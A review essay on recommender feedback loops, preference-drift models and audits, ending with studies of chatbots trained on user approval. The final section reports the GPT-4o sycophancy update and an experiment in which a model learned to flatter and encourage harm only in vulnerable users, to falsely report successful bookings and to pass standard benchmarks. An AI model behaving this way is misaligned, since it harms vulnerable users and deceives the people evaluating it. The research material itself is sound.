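Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm as X had built it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed, and about half of them were assigned to switch to the chronological feed. The other 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed, and about half of them were assigned to switch to the ranked feed.

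Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, about 25 percent of those who switched it on considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Affective polarisation, party loyalty and wellbeing did not change detectably.

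Switching the algorithm off did not undo this. The estimated effect was 0.017 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction, with a p-value of 0.453. Those two figures imply a 95 percent interval of about −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes a reversal anywhere near 0.12 standard deviations.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. Users who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, so even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off did not noticeably change the kinds of account they followed. If that is the mechanism, a chronological feed preserves much of the algorithm's earlier effect. This would help explain the Meta result, since that experiment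 only switched the algorithm off. It also supports the suspicion that audits with a chronological baseline understate an algorithm's effect.

However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the evidence for the two steps of this explanation comes from different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more often white than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who reject the default setting may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as a desire for control.

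The study also included an audit, in which a browser extension saved the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts were 19.9 percent more common in the ranked feed, and posts by news organisations were 58.1 percent less common. The first figure is close to the 23.3 percent that Morosini and colleagues measured with test accounts in November 2024, so test accounts were a reasonable substitute for real users when measuring at least this property of the feed.

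### Auditing the algorithm and its users together

In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) define a sociotechnical audit as an algorithm audit combined with a user audit, which changes what users see and observes how they respond. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) applies the method to X, using a browser extension that sets participants' timelines to ranked or chronological, records the posts they see and collects their opinions of those posts.

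Lam and colleagues' own study tested a premise of online advertising, which is that people respond better to advertisements chosen for them using their personal data. The researchers recruited Americans who used Chrome on a computer, 244 of whom completed the two-week study. In the first week, a browser extension recorded the advertisements each person received. The researchers then paired participants at random, and in the second week the extension replaced each person's advertisements with those meant for their partner.

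People were more interested in their own advertisements than in their partner's, rating them 3.89 and 2.74 respectively on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. The gap was larger for women (1.34 points) than for men (0.93), and larger for Black participants (1.50) than for white ones (1.06). Ending targeting might therefore hurt some groups more than others.

But participants also rated individual advertisements aimed at their partner, before and after the week of swapping. Their interest in these rose by 16.9 percent on average, while their interest in advertisements aimed at themselves fell by 1.6 percent. Lam and colleagues infer that people get used to the advertisements they see, and that repeated exposure accounts for part of the apparent success of targeting. An algorithm audit could have compared the advertisements but would have missed this change in the people. If it is real,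 it is a small case of preference drift, a change in what someone wants caused by what they have been shown.

The evidence for this second finding is weaker than for the first. No group kept its own advertisements for both weeks, so answering the same questions twice may have affected the ratings. In the second week, people also slightly preferred advertisements they had not seen, which doesn't fit a simple effect of familiarity. But participants presumably kept seeing their own advertisements on their phones, which would have weakened any real effect. The ratings measure interest, and the study could not test whether people bought anything. Participants clicked on only 123 of about 315,000 advertisements.

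### Why the results differ

The experiments on YouTube videos and X varied different things for very different lengths of time:

| Treatment | People | Exposure | Policy views | Feelings towards the other party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slanted recommendations on a replica of YouTube | 6,044 | 23 minutes on average | Two small shifts, otherwise none detected | No consistent effect |
| Fewer hostile posts on X | 727 | 7 days | Not the main outcome | About 2 degrees warmer |
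| More hostile posts on X | 529 | 7 days | Not the main outcome | About 2.5 degrees colder |
| X's algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | None detected |
| X's algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected | None detected |

Short exposure can't fully explain the weak results on the replica. The researchers reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in the journal PNAS and found a median exposure of only 101 seconds, yet many of these experiments had clear effects. Those studies typically gave people a message chosen to persuade them, whereas the replica's two versions differed by half a video at most, and participants could avoid what they disliked. A recommender that shifts someone's viewing by half a video every evening could still have a large effect over a year, but no experiment of this kind has run long enough to find out.

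The two experiments on X seem to conflict over affective polarisation, probably mainly because one treatment was stronger. Piccardi and colleagues changed partisan feelings within a week, using an extension that removed nearly all of the most hostile posts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such feelings are too rigid to change much over a short period, but their experiment only switched users between X's feeds. This altered thousands of posts of every kind and changed the share of conservative ones by only about three percentage points.

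Leaving a platform is an even stronger treatment, because it also removes the accounts that people have come to follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not reach the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation removes friends, news and advertisements along with the recommender, so these experiments can't show which of them was responsible.

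### Rare harms inside a small average

Stray and colleagues describe the paradox that most experiments on media find very small effects, even though everything people believe must come from some kind of information. They suggest that the effects may build up over years, or may be large for a few people and close to zero for everyone else.

If a feed affects only some of its users, then

average effect = share of users affected × effect on each of them

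The upper limit of 0.04 in the gun control experiment would allow 8 percent of conservatives to move half the length of the scale if nobody else moved. That is hardly plausible after 23 minutes of video. But after a year of weight-loss clips, an equally small average change could result from large changes in a small group of vulnerable users, which is what parents worry about.

Small average effects take very large samples to detect. An experiment needs about 1,600 people per group to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in everyone, by the convention used for the hiring filter (5 percent significance and 80 percent power). If the feed instead shifts 1 percent of users by a full standard deviation, the average shift is 0.01 standard deviations, and the experiment needs about 157,000 people per group. Asking about attitudes beforehand reduces both numbers, but the larger experiment would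 still be far beyond most academic budgets. The researchers behind the replica thought their samples were already close to the largest they could recruit for such a long task.

It is easier to look for the affected group directly if researchers know who belongs to it. The replica's researchers compared people by age, education, political interest and use of YouTube and found no differences in the effect. Piccardi and colleagues found no differences by party. Neither check would reveal a vulnerability that the survey didn't cover. None of the experiments in the table tested teenagers' body image, so their small average effects are weak evidence about the fifteen-year-old.

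### When one person's feed affects another

Most randomised experiments assume that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and Pappalardo and colleagues warn that experiments on recommenders may violate it.

Suppose a company shows half its users more hostile posts, and this makes them 2 degrees colder towards the other party. They then write angrier posts, and their friends in the control group read these and become 1 degree colder. Comparing the two groups would give an effect of 1 degree, half the true figure. If the friends reacted against the anger and became warmer instead, the comparison would exaggerate the effect.

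Piccardi's participants were such a small share of X's users that they must rarely have encountered one another there, so this bias was probably negligible. But a small experiment measures only what happens when one person's feed changes and everyone else's stays the same. If X demoted hostile posts for all its users, the people who write them would lose most of their audience, and some might write something else. The total effect could then be much larger than 2 degrees. A platform could estimate this total effect by changing the feed for whole cities or countries at once, but it would then have only a few dozen places to compare instead of thousands of people.

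## Models of users whose preferences change

The Facebook experiments of 2020 lasted three months and the one on X about seven weeks, too short to measure the effects of years of use. To study longer periods, researchers model how a preference changes from one round of recommendations to the next and calculate the long-term result. These models can show which properties of the feed and the user determine whether a small shift fades, levels off or keeps growing, but they are no substitute for measuring attitude change.

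### A toy loop

The following model is an illustration and doesn't describe any real platform. Let d be the distance of a user's preference from neutral, such as how much more a teenager wants weight-loss clips than the average user does. In each round the feed offers content slightly further out than her preference, and she moves a little towards it. Friends, school and habit pull her back towards the taste she started with. Together this gives

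next d = (1 + kg − m) × d + m × (starting d)

- g is the recommender's exaggeration. If g is 0.5, a user at 0.05 gets content at 0.075.
- k is the user's response to exposure, the share of the gap between her taste and the content that she closes in each round.
- m is the pull back, the share of the distance to her starting taste that she recovers in each round.

Suppose she starts at 0.05, with g = 0.5 and k = 0.1, so that kg = 0.05.

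| Round | d with no pull back (m = 0) | d with some pull back (m = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.133 | 0.082 |
| 60 | 0.934 | 0.098 |

Without the pull, d keeps growing, but with it, d settles at 0.10, twice the starting value. Users with and without the pull are identical after one round, because the pull has no effect until the user has moved, and they are still hard to tell apart after five rounds.

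In general, d settles if m is larger than kg, and it settles at m × (starting d)/(m − kg). When m is only slightly larger than kg, small differences have a large effect on this level. For example, reducing m from 0.1 to 0.06 raises it from 0.10 to 0.30.

An auditor can estimate g by running a test account with a fixed behaviour policy and comparing what the account watches with what the feed then offers it. The account can't be used to estimate k or m, because its preferences don't change in response to what it sees. Its results therefore fit both columns of the table equally well. The auditor can still use the equation to report that, if g is 0.5, the preference runs away only if k is more than twice m. Experiments on people would be needed to establish whether that condition holds.

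### Two systems joined together

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give the general form of such models. The recommender and the user each have an internal state, which changes with what comes in and determines what goes out:

next state = f(state, input, noise)

output = h(state, input, noise)

The user responds to the recommender's output, and the resulting clicks become the recommender's next input. Together they form a coupled dynamical system. The user's state could be a preference, a mood or an attention span, but the auditor normally sees only the outputs.

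Dean and colleagues count only models in which recommendations change the user's state, which excludes simulations with fixed tastes, such as the one by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. A feedback loop can still cause harm when tastes are fixed. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) reports a simulation in which a recommender's initial bias grew over successive rounds. The bias grew more for women, who were a minority of the users and had supplied fewer ratings.

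One of their examples concerns boredom. A user's attention span halves in every round, and the quality of the recommended video replenishes it:

next attention = 0.5 × attention + quality

watch time = quality × attention

If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. Suppose the platform then cuts quality to 0.5. Watch time immediately falls to 1, then declines to 0.5 over the following rounds as attention shrinks. In a one-round test, halving quality would appear to halve watch time, but in the long run it cuts watch time by three-quarters.

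### Models that run away

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) asked when a user's interests become extreme. They call a loop degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from where it began. In their simplest case, the next interest is (1 + K) × interest + b. This is the toy equation with K = kg − m and b = m × (starting d). Interest grows without limit if K is positive and settles if K is between −2 and 0.

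The main theorem covers users who respond partly at random. Roughly, if a user keeps seeing an item, their interest in it will eventually become extreme, provided that the interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. This condition is very weak, and it includes no pull back towards moderate interest that could stop the process.

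They also simulated a user who sees 5 of 100 items in each round. Clicking on an item changes her interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it changes her interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. Her interests became extreme under all five recommenders tested, most slowly under one that chose items at random. They became extreme fastest under a recommender that was given advance information about which items would gain interest most quickly and always showed those. This recommender also maximised clicks over the long run.

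That last result is a reason to worry about recommenders trained for long-term engagement, since they can get more clicks by changing what users want. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that even a recommender that optimises only for the next click can cause unwanted shifts. It proposes estimating these shifts and penalising them directly.

Jiang and colleagues found that a steady supply of new items can stop the process, because no single item then appears often enough. But they treat items as unrelated, so tiring of one fasting video doesn't change a user's interest in the next. On a real app, a constant supply of new fasting videos would probably not help much.

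*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) dropped that assumption. Its recommender uses matrix factorisation, so a reaction to one video affects the scores of similar ones. It converts each score into a predicted probability that the user will like the video, so a score of 0 means 50 percent and a score of 1 means 73 percent. The user's actual probability is always a little more extreme than the prediction. For a moderately sensitive user, it is about 85 percent at a score of 1. The recommender learns from the user's clicks and raises its estimate, and the user's actual probability rises again.

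They proved that this chase has only one resting point, at which every score is zero, and that any departure from it grows. In simulations, the user came to either like or dislike almost every item with near certainty. Even when problematic videos made up only 0.1 percent of the catalogue, a user with an initial leaning towards them received more and more, with borderline videos acting as a bridge. They leave open how fast any of this happens.

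They also ran an experiment at Facebook, with about 37,000 users in each of two groups. All had been getting many videos that a classifier flagged as borderline nudity. For three weeks, Facebook cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for one group. That group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent. This is useful evidence that the extra exposure wasn't serving the users well. The experiment doesn't test the model, because nobody measured whether the users' preferences had changed.

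### Borrowing from psychology

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) criticised both models. They consider unlimited interest in one kind of content implausible. Jiang and colleagues could reply that their interest score is only a scale, and that an infinite score means a click probability approaching 1. But Curmei and colleagues also doubt that real people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. Their more serious objection is that, in the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, the recommender's internal estimate directly affects what the user likes, although the user sees only the videos.

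They propose starting from effects that psychologists have already documented, and they formalise three:

- Mere exposure makes people like what they see often. In each round, the preference moves a fixed share of the way towards the recommended item.
- Hedonic adaptation returns people to a baseline. The preference moves a fixed share of the way back, whatever the feed contains.
- Operant conditioning makes people seek what was better than expected and avoid what was worse. The preference moves towards an item or away from it, depending on the surprise.

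For a recommender that exaggerates by g, adding the first two gives exactly the toy equation, where k comes from mere exposure and m from hedonic adaptation.

Experiments support both effects, though none of them studied feeds. In one cited study, each additional showing of an invented product, such as a smoke filter, raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 if the showing drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. These results make it plausible that k and m are both above zero, but give little indication of how large they are over months of scrolling.

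Curmei and colleagues proved that preferences in their models always stay within limits, even without hedonic adaptation. Their recommender has a fixed catalogue, whereas the toy recommender can always find something more extreme, so preferences in the first column of the toy table have no such limit. If the most extreme clip available were at 0.3, the teenager's preference would approach 0.3 and go no further. An auditor should therefore find out how extreme the available content is, as well as how strongly the feed exaggerates.

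The three effects produce different patterns. Under mere exposure, ratings stay fairly constant while the content gradually changes. Under operant conditioning, ratings swing because a user who gets more and more of a favourite comes to expect it, is disappointed and loses interest. Curmei and colleagues say they know of no such swings in the psychological literature, so this part of the model may be wrong. They tested none of the predictions on data from a real recommender.

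They also show how an audit could mistake steering for good service. They built a recommender that offers only items in the direction the user's preference has just moved. It did worse than a standard recommender for users with fixed tastes, but scored higher on both engagement and diversity for users subject to the mere-exposure effect, because it kept pushing them toward something new. An auditor who checked only those two measures would have preferred it.

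*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) shows that adding a penalty for harm to a recommender's objective may leave its best recommendations unchanged if the calculation ignores how users' preferences respond to recommendations.

### Users who push back

The users in these models never notice that they are changing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who does notice. Whenever her opinion has moved further from its starting point than she will tolerate, she divides her probability of clicking by a fixed number, whereas a passive user always clicks with the same probability.

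Take a user whose opinion starts at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, on a platform that always recommends content at 1. After each click, her new opinion is an average of her original opinion (weight 0.4), her current one (0.3) and the recommendation (0.3). If she always clicks, she ends up at 0.43. If she clicks half the time, she ends up at 0.24 on average. A reactive user with a tolerance of 0.2 clicks less and less until she effectively stops, and her opinion returns to 0.

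This defence is weaker if her friends keep clicking, because their opinions change and influence hers even after she has stopped using the feed. The defence also means giving up whatever she enjoyed about the content. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh find that reacting leaves her better off only if she cares enough about keeping her original opinion.

The result depends heavily on the model's rule that the probability of clicking can fall but never recover, which means that anyone who keeps crossing the tolerance eventually quits. Real users may well come back after a week off. The proofs also assume that the platform recommends the same thing forever, so the recommender never responds to the user. Evidence that people steer their feeds makes reactive users plausible, but those people were trying to get better recommendations, and few may monitor their own opinions in the way the model assumes.

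### Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one that changes what it predicts. For example, a forecast of which clips a teenager will watch determines which clips she gets, and so affects what she watches. Perdomo and others introduced the framework of performative prediction to machine learning in 2020. It treats the user population as a whole, so it doesn't require a theory of how any individual's mind works.

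Suppose weight-loss clips would make up 10 percent of a group's viewing without any recommendations, and that every point in the app's prediction adds half a point by getting the clips into more feeds:

actual share = 10% + 0.5 × predicted share

If the app predicts 10 percent, the actual share is 15 percent. The company retrains the model on the new data, so it predicts 15 percent, and the share rises to 17.5 percent. Retraining settles at 20 percent, where the prediction is exactly right. Such a prediction is called performatively stable. If each percentage point added to the prediction raised the share by more than one point, retraining would never settle.

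The framework helps an auditor mainly by separating how accurately a model predicts users' behaviour from how much it influences that behaviour. A company could truthfully say that its model predicts users' interests perfectly, even if the predictions caused half of the viewing they predicted. Comparing predictions with what users watched can't reveal this influence. The auditor has to change the predictions, or at least the feed, and see whether viewing changes as a result.

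The theory doesn't transfer directly to every recommender. Kalimeris and colleagues point out that some, including matrix factorisation systems, don't meet its requirements, so they developed their own model. The theory also describes populations, so it can't show whether everyone watched slightly more or a few people watched far more.

### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

In the "diversity paradox", recommenders seem to make each person's consumption more varied but the population's less varied. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a simulation based on Amazon purchases. In 2026 the same group reached a different conclusion about individuals.

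*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music service Last.fm in a simulation. The simulation ran for 24 months with each of eight recommenders, which were retrained every month. The adoption rate, which is the probability that a user takes the next item from the recommender's list of 20 instead of choosing independently, ranged from 0 to 1.

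They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few. Someone who buys two products five times each has a coefficient of 0, which rises to 0.4 if they buy one product nine times and the other once.

The first half of the paradox is that, at the end of the two years, individual consumption was generally more even at higher adoption rates, slightly on Amazon and markedly on Last.fm. But at any given adoption rate, individual consumption became less even over the months. Users who relied more on recommendations started with a more varied mix, and their consumption then narrowed like everyone else's.

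Collective diversity depended on the platform and the recommender. On Amazon, concentration generally rose with adoption. Under the SpectralCF recommender, the collective coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, and customers' purchases became much more alike. On Last.fm, the changes were small, and ItemKNN directed new listeners to niche artists.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop progressively narrows what individuals consume. This is doubtful because they report the narrowing at all adoption rates, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. The more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, under which simulated users draw 40 percent of their options from items they have already consumed often and 40 percent from items popular with everyone. They would probably settle into habits without any recommender. The Gini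 coefficient also does not account for the number of items, so a listener who divides her time equally between two artists counts as perfectly diverse.

The comparison over time is still valuable, because anyone who looked only at the final month would have concluded that recommendations broaden people's consumption and missed that everyone's was narrowing.

### Fitting a model to real users

To estimate k and m in the toy loop, a researcher would need to do roughly the following:

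1. Measure each user's preference repeatedly and independently of the feed, for example with a survey or by offering a random selection of clips.
2. Randomise how far the recommended content lies from the user's preference. Otherwise exposure simply follows taste, and the two are hard to separate.
3. Regress each change in preference on two gaps, the one between the content and the current preference and the one between the starting preference and the current one. The coefficients are estimates of k and m.

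Platform logs are relatively easy to get, but they record clicks rather than preferences, which Jiang and colleagues name as a main limitation of their own work. The same fall in clicks could come from a bored user who has lost interest, or from a reactive user who has acquired a taste for the content but is holding back because her opinion has moved so far. Curmei and colleagues add that recommenders derive their descriptions of items from the behaviour of these same changing users, so the descriptions may also be biased.

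Even perfect measurements can leave a model unidentified, meaning that different parameter values fit the data equally well. For example, an auditor might start observing two users after they have been on an app for a year, without knowing what they were like before.

| | User A | User B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting taste (unknown to the auditor) | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Pull back, m | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Response times exaggeration, kg | 0.05 | 0.15 |
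| Resulting equation for the next d | 0.95d + 0.005 | 0.95d + 0.005 |
| Where d settles with this feed | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Where d settles if the feed stops exaggerating | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The equations for A and B are identical, so further observation can't distinguish the two users. But the feed has doubled A's preference and quadrupled B's, a difference an auditor would want to know about. An intervention that stops the feed from exaggerating would reveal the difference, because in the next round A's preference would fall from 0.10 to 0.095 and B's from 0.10 to 0.085.

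The effect of switching off a feed's algorithm can be hard to interpret for the same reason. When people on X turned the algorithm off, their views may have stayed the same because the pull back towards their earlier views is weak, or because the accounts they followed kept the feed exaggerated.

### Whether such models can show anything

A strong objection to these models is that a modeller can get any result by choosing the right assumptions. Preferences grow without limit in one model and stay within limits in another. In the simulations by Kalimeris and colleagues, a recommender that sticks more closely to a user's predicted favourites narrows the feed faster. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024), where creators also adapt to their audiences, the same change reduces polarisation. The first study measures a single user's feed and the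 second measures the whole system, but a company or its critics could cite whichever result suited them.

Dean and colleagues reply that a model shows which quantities to measure, and that even a model that fails is informative. They cite a test that found a violation of a common assumption in recommender design, that a user's enjoyment of a given option doesn't change as she gets more of it. In the toy loop, the question of whether feeds radicalise people becomes whether kg is larger than m, which evidence could settle.

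This reply is still largely untested. In their own review of recommender models, Dean and colleagues found that most work tries to anticipate or control effects on society, and they call for more work that monitors real interactions. A model with enough free parameters can also be fitted to almost any data after the fact. A stricter test would be to estimate k and m from the first weeks of an experiment, publish a forecast for the later weeks, and then compare that forecast with the results.

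The equations can at least help decide how long such an experiment should run. In the toy loop, users with and without a pull back differ by 0.0025 after five rounds and by 0.05 after 20. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so if people's answers vary equally in both cases, the longer experiment needs about 1/400 as many participants to detect the difference.

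## Chatbots trained on user approval

Chatbots have two kinds of feedback loop, even though they write a new reply to every message rather than picking from items that other people have made, as recommenders do. Within a conversation, each reply affects what the user writes next, and the chatbot's next reply depends on the whole exchange so far. During training, users' ratings of past replies help determine how the next version of the model answers everyone.

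Both loops can encourage sycophancy, which means putting a user's approval ahead of accuracy or the user's interests. If a teenager tells a chatbot that she plans to skip lunch for a month and it praises her discipline, the reply is sycophantic. A kind tone alone is not sycophantic, since the chatbot could sympathise with her unhappiness and still advise her to eat.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, its chatbot with about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

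OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

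Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has 70 percent of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.81 to 0.69. If the users' ratings stay the same but approval has 60 percent of the weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.72.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company released the update on the basis of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

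The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to get more approval should do well on such a test even if its advice has not improved.

### What a one-round test misses

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An audit that scores only the chatbot's first reply also misses these changes.

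Suppose a chatbot abandons a correct answer 5 percent of the time when a user objects. An auditor who objects once per conversation will report a failure rate of 5 percent. If a user objects 25 times, and each objection has the same independent chance of success, the chatbot abandons the answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 percent. Real conversations won't follow this formula exactly, because earlier objections may make the chatbot more or less likely to change its answer. The auditor has to run long conversations to measure the actual rate.

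The GPT-4o case is an imperfect example, since OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, for either single replies or longer conversations. Scoring single replies might well have caught the flattery, but it couldn't have shown what happens when an angry user gets agreement, writes something angrier and gets agreement again.

### When only a few users reward harm

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what training on user ratings could do in an extreme case. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeated the following cycle:

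1. The model answered simulated users, whose situations another language model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated the answers, and in some settings also wrote follow-up messages.
3. Training made the well-rated answers more likely and the badly rated ones less likely.

The researchers deliberately used ratings that a model could exploit. In one setting, users tempted by drugs or violence approved of encouragement, and within a few cycles the model was encouraging them. In another, a ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

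Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the users in the therapy-like setting exploitable. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. The table uses invented average ratings between 0 and 1 to show why training can have this result.

| How the model answers | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Overall average |
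| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honestly to everyone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.788 |
| With encouragement to everyone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
| With encouragement only to the 2% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the ratings, so training moves away from it. Treating the two groups differently gives the highest average rating, if the model can tell them apart. In the main experiment, the background descriptions portrayed the exploitable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the researchers removed the mention of gullibility.

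An auditor who plays only an average user would see only the honest answers. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent exploitable users scored the same as before training. An auditor who drew users at random would need about 150 of them for a 95 percent chance of including at least one exploitable user. That user would also have to raise the right subject, and one bad conversation in 150 would barely affect an average. It is more efficient to vary the simulated user's traits deliberately and report the results for each kind of user.

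Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped reporting false successes but started talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

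These older experiments used simulated users and models of at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers themselves called one of the settings unrealistic. They show that training on user ratings can produce targeted harm, but not that it has done so in a commercial chatbot. The GPT-4o episode confirmed part of the concern, since OpenAI had used user ratings to train a commercial model and they had probably made it more sycophantic. But OpenAI described a general change, which users noticed within days, whereas harm confined to 2 percent of users could have lasted much longer.

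### How agreeable chatbots affect people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

People the chatbot endorsed rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, by 6 to 9 percent depending on the kind of trust, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imaginary quarrel. Telling people the reply came from an AI made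 them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

A longer study found smaller effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, people given the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) and came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. They spent no less time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not detectably change.

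There is also some evidence that one effect built up over the three weeks. People felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. The chatbots kept no memory between sessions, so the growth probably came from a change in the people. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then persisted.

Agreement can also leave people with wrong beliefs about facts. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices answered a quiz before and after using a chatbot to solve problems. A less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones.

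### An experiment with the opposite result

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each of 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 such tasks and first stated which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

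The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet the choices of participants who leaned in opposite directions moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together. If participants had simply absorbed the chatbot's slant, their choices would have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent expected the gap to widen.

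Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this convergence, but people's choices were still no further apart than those of people without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the useful information still in the replies and to people discounting flattery when they expect it. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or gave more opposing arguments.

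The difference from Cheng and colleagues' results may be partly because quarrels are more personal than investments, though Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between subjective and objective ones. The choice of baseline probably matters more. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so their experiment can't show whether people would have judged themselves more fairly with no chatbot at all. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group with no adviser, and found that people with a somewhat sycophantic adviser moved less towards their initial leaning, on average, than people in that group.

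Findings about what users want also seem to conflict. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if most people like a chatbot to be about as agreeable as today's models already are. In that case, training on average approval might keep sycophancy at roughly its present level instead of increasing it further. An average can still hide a minority who reward much more sycophancy, a case that Williams and colleagues simulated.

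### How common sycophancy is

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models of the GPT-4o generation and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases.

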